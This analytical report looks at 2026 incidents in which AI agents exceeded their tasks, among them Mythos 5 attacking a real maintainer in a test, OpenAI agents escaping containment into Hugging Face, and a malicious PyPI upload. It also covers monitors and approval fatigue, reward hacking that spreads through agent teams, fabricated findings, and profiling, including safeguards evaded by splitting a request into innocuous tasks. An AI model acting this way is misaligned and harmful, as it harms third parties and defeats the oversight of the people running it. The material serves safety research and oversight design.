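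The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the test and has since started adding it. It has also stopped granting internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters. The researchers tested whether better information would have stopped it.

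The researchers resumed the task from just before the malicious submission, using a summary of the work so far. They then added to the summary up to 16 clarifications that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. A simulator without internet access answered all the tool calls, so nobody was at risk.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number of attacks to 3 in 25 runs. By the Wilson formula from the previous section, the true rate with the prohibition could be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

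An explicit rule therefore stopped the model far more often than facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. For an agent on a long job, the instruction "Don't create accounts or contact anyone" is probably safer than an explanation that the websites belong to real organisations. But three attacks in 25 is still far too many for a prohibition to be the only safeguard. The researchers put the rule in the summary, and it might have worked better in the user's own instructions.

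The original summaries had made matters worse by using words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so a guess made early in the run reappeared later as part of the record. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones before their replays, but Mythos 5 still attacked. An agent building a database could also carry a mistake forward through its notes. For example, it might note once that two companies are the same and rely on that note for the next hundred rows.

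Mythos 5 also used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish. They had no access to the training process, so this explanation is tentative.

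Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 but was slight or absent for the other four.

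### Do newer models behave better?

Every replay started in the middle of an attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built a test in which the agent had to start one itself. It has 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

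| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
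| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs filled the context window before they were due to end. Claude Fable 5.2 came too late to be tested.

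Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the reason is disputed. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the reasoning of later Anthropic models. Both explanations could be partly true, but if the models improved mainly because they recognised the test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work.

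GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with a real network. Its actions still went beyond the task, and Mythos 5 had been just as confident that a person was simulated when that person was real.

The rates also vary widely between tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a simulation of a different incident, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time and Mythos 5 about 80%. In the institute's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1% or less. Users can't infer from either test how often one of these models will exceed an ordinary task.

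### Hugging Face and other accidental attacks

An intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over the weekend of 11 July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to an AI agent system that acted without human direction throughout. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

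The intruder came from OpenAI, which was running an internal cybersecurity test. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment. Internet access was therefore part of the cause, as in the AISI incident, but here the agents were supposed to be confined. According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards weren't protecting Hugging Face during the test.

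Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public datasets. If they had, anyone building a database from an altered dataset could have copied false values from a source they trusted, and checking the database against that dataset would not have revealed the errors.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four more incidents, in which its models reached the real internet because someone had misconfigured a test. In all four, the models had been told that there was no internet access. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection where programmers get most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Coding agents also install packages, often to write a scraper, so they can run harmful code without reading a misleading page.

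In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. Agents make a similar error in data collection when they confuse two companies and enter a wrong value in a table, but an agent with enough access can act on that confusion. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

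Martin says the common failure in all of these incidents, and in a similar one at Meta, was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Anthropic's later tests suggest that monitoring can work, depending on what the monitor watches. New monitors that can block actions while a model is running caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied most closely. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because they also accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. This is another reason for a reviewer to start from an agent's logs rather than its own account.

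### What this means for ordinary data collection

These incidents are weak evidence about how often an agent will misbehave while filling in a table. The users had asked for a cyberattack on a simulated target, the usual safeguards were off, and many of the challenges were extremely hard. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but many of the transcripts came from tests and training, so the result is only partly reassuring about customers' work.

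Some of the conditions do occur in data collection. The agent works for hours without a person watching, loses the full record of its actions, and meets obstacles to finishing. The institute believes that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and less acceptable solutions. Some cells in a database can be nearly impossible to fill, because some facts aren't published anywhere. If the user demands a complete table, the agent has a reason to invent a value or to look where it shouldn't. A codebook that accepts "not found after search" gives the agent a legitimate way to finish, which none of the misconfigured challenges provided.

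Agents do cut corners in less dramatic ways. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. The likely equivalents in data collection are small: registering an account in the user's name, getting around a block on automated visitors, or writing to a company under a false pretext to get a price list. These do far less damage than malicious code, and a user might not notice them or might even welcome the extra data.

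None of these tests measured how often agents do that. To find out, researchers could ask agents for ordinary tables in which some facts lie behind a login page or a notice refusing automated access. They would build the websites themselves, so that no outsider was affected, and use the logs to count how often each agent stopped, asked, or went in anyway. They should run the experiment with and without an explicit rule, because the replays suggest that the rule could account for most of the difference in agents' behavior.

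## How people supervise coding agents in use

Ciaran Martin complained that nobody had been monitoring the agents involved in the accidental attacks of 2026. Ordinary users also leave agents unattended, and the agents' makers hold nearly all the data on how often and for how long.

### How long agents work unattended

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

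The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled. Building a large database is probably one of these rare long jobs, so the median is a poor guide to how long it takes.

Users supervised differently as they gained experience:

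| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent but step in only when they need to. That may be right, but the second row is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every action can object at the next prompt, so they have little reason to interrupt. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People evidently notice when an agent is stuck, but they may not notice when it copies a height from the wrong row.

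Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This could help the travel writer if the agent asks whether a lighthouse that went dark in 1988 counts, but it doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong.

Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether someone reviews the work later.

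These figures all date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscriptions have started in auto mode, so the share of sessions in which nobody approves individual actions is probably much higher now. There seem to be no comparable public figures for Codex or Gemini CLI. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* comes from outside the companies that make these agents, but it also uses Claude Code data, from a proprietary dataset. Readers therefore depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish, and Anthropic benefits if people trust its agents to work alone.

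### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another gradually stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

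It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and approve the agent's commands. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
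|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that asks before opening each new website could produce 50 prompts in an afternoon.

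Real users might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, and a classifier may be much worse at recognising a subtler breach, such as registering an account to get past a login page.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

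Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, including scrapers. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Users do exercise judgment when the question is worth asking. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of the plan rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference is large. The travel writer can tell whether it makes sense to start from the tourist board's list, but she has no good way to judge the forty-third request to open a page.

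The experiment concerned commands, so it can't show how carefully people check a finished table. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too readily, and a neat table with a link in every row seems likely to encourage it. No one seems to have measured how many errors people overlook for this reason in databases built by agents.

### What each means of supervision catches

Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. For the lighthouse table, the main options would catch different problems:

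| Means | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Registering an account, or emailing a lighthouse keeper under a pretext | A false value on a page that the user let the agent open |
| Restricting the sites | Relying on an unknown hobbyist's page, or sending data to a stranger | Misreading the coastguard's register |
| Isolating the agent's files | Reading the writer's bank details, or overwriting her other work | Anything the agent does on the web |
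| Keeping logs | A cell whose cited page the agent never opened | Everything, until someone reads them |
| Reviewing the plan | A vague definition of "height", or a bad starting list | Departures from the plan |
| Reviewing the data | Wrong heights, and missing lighthouses if the reviewer has another list | Misconduct that left no trace in the table |

Restricting which sites an agent can use works best when the user already knows where the facts are. Under lancegui's plan for state laws, the agent checks the legislature's website first, then those of the courts and agencies, and uses county pages only if there are no statewide forms. The harness could enforce most of this with a list of permitted domains. On Marrow, the same approach would work for tower heights but not for visitor access, because the writer doesn't know which local websites have the notices. If she permits too few sites,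 many entries in the table will be "not found".

Sandboxing confines the agent's programs to certain files and connections. With a sandbox, Goldsmith-Pinkham would not have had to refuse a sub-agent's requests for private folders one by one. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since every new capability needs configuring. A user in a hurry may avoid that work by granting far more access than the job needs.

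lancegui adds a cheap safeguard, which is to save a checkpoint of the project with Git, a program that records successive versions of files. If a batch of rows turns out to be bad, the researcher can return to the version before it. Git can't take back an email, though.

The plan also sets checks for each stage. After the agents research their batches of states, every state must have a row, and every row must have an official link or the entry "No statute found". A short program can check most of this, but a row that links to the wrong statute can still pass.

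### Showing the intermediate steps

A reviewer who sees only the finished table has to work out where any errors came from. In *Carnot*, Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that answers questions about large collections of files and shows its work along the way. It first turns the request into a plan, displays the plan as a list and a diagram, and waits for the user's criticism before starting. Each step then gets its own cell in a notebook, an interactive document that combines code with its results. The user can run one step at a time and inspect its purpose, its code or instructions, and its input and output data.

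Suppose an analyst asks which complaints about a product are most common. After the first few steps, she sees that a filter uses only the ratings, not the text of the reviews. She edits that filter, and Carnot continues from there without repeating the earlier steps. An ordinary research agent would have given her a polished paragraph that didn't show the mistake, and she might have paid for a whole new run to fix it.

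The same display could help with the lighthouses. If a step merged the two official lists by name, the writer could spot that Skell Point and South Light were the same lighthouse before the agent spent an hour researching both.

Carnot works on files the user has uploaded. An agent on the open web often chooses its next search after reading the previous page, so its plan can't show every step in advance. Russo and colleagues present a demonstration, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether people find more errors with a display like Carnot's. It may not help if approval fatigue leads people to click through 200 cells as quickly as they would 200 prompts. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in several tables, showing the steps to only half of the reviewers, and counting the errors each group finds in an hour.

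### Agents that check other agents

When people can't read every step, another model can, as the classifier in auto mode does. Anthropic commissioned a test by the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 kinds of planted instruction ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Without any reviewer, 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's reviewer therefore greatly reduced the success rate, while the Claude models resisted nearly every attempt even without the classifier. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

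Teams of agents are harder to supervise, because a fault can lie between the parts that different agents worked on. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

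Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the job into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while teams of the other four models scored 12 to 17 points lower than the single agents. A team's good result on one job is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

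Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. In the sepsis task, teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points after statistical adjustment for these differences in behaviour. In the recommender task, the explanation held up consistently only for Opus 4.7.

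Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. A group chat didn't reliably help either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agents' results on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender.

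A database built by a team has similar gaps. One helper may record heights from sea level and another from the ground, or two helpers may list the same lighthouse under different names. Each part looks fine by itself. The experiments suggest giving every helper the same codebook and making one agent responsible for the whole table, with permission to edit any row. This extrapolates from software and consulting tasks done only by Claude models, but it takes little effort to try.

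### Shortcuts that spread through a team

Agents that share a record can reuse one another's bad work as well as their good work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The agents were told to report a task they couldn't complete and were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test.

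Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

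In one experiment, rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat in the record still shows later agents how to pass the test.

Warnings worked much better when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate lowered this to 12, and two lowered it to 2. In a separate experiment where the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

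Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

These were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But similar cheating could spread among agents building a table. Suppose the harness accepts any row with a link in every cell, and one helper gets its rows accepted by linking every cell to the tourist board's home page. In a system like Web2BigTable, where helpers read one another's sections, the others could learn to do the same within minutes. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For a database, that could mean comparing a random sample of cells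 with their sources. Deleting rejected rows from the shared record may also help, though Vaid didn't test this.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require logs and human oversight for some AI systems, but most web-collection jobs, such as compiling a table of lighthouses, will fall outside these rules. The rules apply to high-risk systems, which are those intended for certain sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and those that are part of certain regulated products.

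The rules aren't in force yet. They were due to apply to the sensitive uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before. They will now apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), says the rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need.

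The Act divides responsibilities between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. Under the logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The rule doesn't explicitly require a record of each value's source, so a system could probably comply without keeping the provenance a database reviewer needs.

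The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs for at least six months.

A general coding agent could count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, depending on how its maker describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would include a system if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, having a person involved doesn't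 exempt a system. A company that turned a coding agent into a tool for ranking job applicants could also take on a provider's duties. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and setting that produce the bias. Anthropic's experiment supports this criticism, because the testers paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Showing them fewer prompts would probably have helped more than reminding them about automation bias.

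### Checking steps or checking results

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani calls the most hands-off form of supervision "management by exception", in which a person steps in only when something fails.

When the goal is an accurate database, there is a strong case for checking the agent's results instead of approving its steps. The travel writer could spend an hour answering permission prompts and learn almost nothing about whether the heights are right. If she spent that hour checking a random sample of them, she could estimate the error rate. She can also easily reject a bad table, since the agent can build another.

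But managing by exception works only if something alerts the person to a problem. An agent that omits Gull Bank or misreads a footnote finishes normally, so the writer has no reason to step in. People who no longer read the sources may also lose the knowledge they need to review the results well. Goldsmith-Pinkham could explain the odd dip in his mortgage data because he knew how the lender codes had changed. Reviewing the results is also too late if the agent has already sent an email in the writer's name.

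Supervision therefore weakens if people stop watching an agent's steps and don't replace that with other checks. Restricted access and an automatic check that can block actions look more promising than manual approval for keeping an agent within its task, and logs can record whatever gets through. Someone still has to check the data for wrong values. Neither these controls nor data checks are much help in deciding whether a database should exist. The user has to decide that when reviewing the plan, because a list of lighthouse keepers' home addresses, for example, can do harm as soon as the agent saves it.

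## Databases about people

A user reviewing an agent's plan will notice a column headed "home address", but the danger is harder to see when every column looks harmless. Suppose someone asks for a table about Marrow's lighthouse keepers. The island newsletter has named the keepers and photographed their gardens, the coastguard publishes a duty rota, and a running club posts its members' routes. The keepers probably don't mind strangers reading any one of these pages, but together the pages show where each keeper lives and which nights the house is empty.

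### The aggregation argument

Privacy researchers call this problem aggregation, or the mosaic effect. The argument that agents make it worse has four premises:

1. Many facts about a person are public, and each is harmless by itself.
2. In combination, they can identify the person or reveal something that no single page states.
3. What protected most people was the effort of finding and combining the facts.
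4. Agents remove most of that effort.

If all four are true, agents expose people whom nobody would have bothered to investigate before.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and arithmetic supports the second. If N people live in a region and independent facts are true of shares p₁, p₂ and so on of them, the expected number who fit every fact is N × p₁ × p₂ × …. Suppose a region has a million people, of whom one in 100 lives in a certain town, one in 50 is a nurse, one in 60 has twins and one in 20 sings in a choir. The expected number who fit all four facts is 0.17, so someone who has mentioned all four online is probably the only match. Real facts are often correlated, which can leave more matches, but it doesn't take many facts to single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and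 gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

Lermen and colleagues call the protection in the third premise "practical obscurity". Researchers showed years ago that they could match anonymous Netflix ratings to named reviewers on other sites, but such methods needed neatly structured data. Anyone who wanted to identify the author of ordinary forum posts had to pay a skilled investigator.

Lermen and colleagues argue that agents make identifying people much cheaper. If an investigator needs four hours per person at $50 an hour, identifying 10,000 people costs $2 million. At the $1 to $4 per person that their agent cost, it would be $10,000 to $40,000. This is their answer to the objection that investigators and data brokers, companies that sell personal records, already do all this. They accept part of that objection, since their agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would.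 Even people worried about AI surveillance concede that governments can buy detailed records of citizens' movements.

This reply is convincing for people whom nobody would have paid $200 to identify. A company could always pay to unmask one persistent critic, but it would rarely have done so for everyone who complained on a forum. The reply is weaker for people who already had a determined enemy, because they were never well protected. Identifying someone is only the first step, so the drop in cost matters most to those who can act on thousands of names, such as governments and organised fraudsters.

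### Identifying pseudonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues ran their main experiment on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each user's posts, then asked an agent with web search to identify the person. Because the profiles were linked, they could check the agent's answers without unmasking anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. They did not publish the agent or its instructions, to make misuse harder.

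The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

| Whose identity the agent sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users, in two smaller sets | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| 33 scientists in anonymised interviews | 27% | 82% |

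The Hacker News result probably overstates the risk to a typical pseudonymous account, because the users tested had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. People who do that have little reason to watch what they reveal, and removing the link afterwards doesn't make their posts more guarded. The interviews are a more realistic test, because Anthropic had published them with identifying details partly redacted. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but they had to check them by hand, so those nine aren't certain.

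In a second set of experiments, the researchers used language models to match accounts against a fixed pool of candidates, without a web-searching agent. They linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. When they split Reddit users' histories in two, they matched up to 68% of the halves among 10,000 candidates at 90% precision. They estimate that recall would still be about 35% with a million candidates, but call this a coarse extrapolation.

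Precision would also fall if many of the people couldn't be found at all. Let π be the share of accounts whose owners are findable, t the share of those that the agent names correctly, and w the share that it names wrongly. If f is the share of unfindable owners to whom it gives a name anyway, then

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

In the Hacker News test, every account owner was findable, and the method named the right person for 67% of them and the wrong person for 7.4%. If only one owner in ten were findable, and the method also named someone for 7.4% of the rest, precision would drop from 90% to 47%. Most of the names would then be wrong, and a careless searcher who accepted them all would be accusing strangers. A careful searcher can avoid this by accepting only the most confident matches. In the Reddit matching test, the method still found about 9% of the findable users at 90%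 precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match.

### Building a profile from a name

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a profile of a person from their full name and workplace or university. The profiles were over 90% accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The agent outperformed human analysts.

They sort the results by how much reasoning they require. Some facts, such as an email address, can be found directly. Others have to be inferred. For example, complaining about waiting to make a "hook turn" suggests that someone drives in Melbourne. The most sensitive results are patterns that emerge only from combining several unrelated sites. Deleting a post may not help. Chen and colleagues found that AI search services often kept showing details from posts that users had deleted.

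A database about people that is 90% accurate is reliable enough to be dangerous, but it still has enough errors to be unfair to the people in it. A profile with 40 facts could contain four false ones, perhaps because they describe someone else with the same name. An employer who reads the profile has no easy way to tell which four are false, and the applicant may never learn that the profile exists.

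Chen and colleagues also tested defences. People can use prompt injection defensively, by placing text on their own pages to confuse a profiling agent. Publishers such as universities can remove hidden data from files and make it harder to link one record to another. These measures may be more dependable, but publishers gain little from taking them.

### Do models refuse to compile profiles?

There seems to be no public test of how often current models refuse to profile a private individual. The identification experiments give only limited evidence. Of the 33 interview attempts, 22 ended in a refusal or without a name, but Lermen and colleagues don't report how many were refusals. In an earlier study of the same interviews, a researcher got around the safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks, which Lermen and colleagues didn't need to do. They doubt that refusals can prevent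 this kind of search, because summarising posts and ranking candidates look like ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar results from real misuse. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security unit on people the unit considered a threat to stability. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions without objecting. Claude refused explicit requests for profiles from users linked to Iran's security agencies, but often agreed to write the surveillance software.

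These failures matter especially for coding agents, because the purpose of a request for help with a scraper or a search page may be less obvious than that of a request for a dossier on a named dissident. But the safeguards had at least partly failed in all of these cases, so they can't show how often refusals work.

A useful test would have agents profile invented people who have realistic web pages. It would compare a direct request with the same job split into programming tasks, and vary whether the target was a private citizen, a politician or the user. It should also count unnecessary refusals, since journalists check politicians' records and people search for lost relatives.

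### Misuse that laboratories have reported

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest example of a harmful database is "fafsearch", a search engine that one French-speaking activist built with Claude. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of justice systems, along with material the activist had stolen. The activist published it on the dark web so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. In one of the break-ins, agents had taken about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

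Other users worked largely from public sources. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese government compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, some of them private citizens. The dossiers recorded birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and anything that might give officials leverage. One operator did work that had previously needed a team of analysts. A unit in Iran had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

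In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and can generate a dossier on any phone number without a court order. The finished system uses models running on the agency's own computers, so banning the consultant's Claude account stopped the development work but left the platform running.

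Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and the company has an interest in appearing vigilant. It also can't see how people use other companies' models. Outside reporting does support one finding. The features of a commercial profiling system aimed at Iranian and Gulf users closely match those of a product that journalists had described in 2023 from a leaked brochure.

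People were using models to sort personal data before these cases. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a case from Anthropic's August 2025 report in which a member of a Russian-speaking forum had Claude analyse people's browsing records. The resulting profiles of each person's interests and habits helped the user choose whom to attack.

Unreliable agents can also hinder criminals. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which Claude did most of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes the report's finding that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that it didn't have. The spies therefore had to check its results.

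That finding is a year old and concerns hacking, where a false result soon becomes obvious because the password doesn't work. A false entry in a list of dissidents may never come to light. If the police question everyone on the list, the agent's mistake harms an innocent person but has little effect on the police. Unreliability therefore protects people only when the user needs accurate data and can find the errors.

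### The dispute over domestic surveillance

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

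Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but thinks the law on domestic surveillance hasn't caught up with AI.

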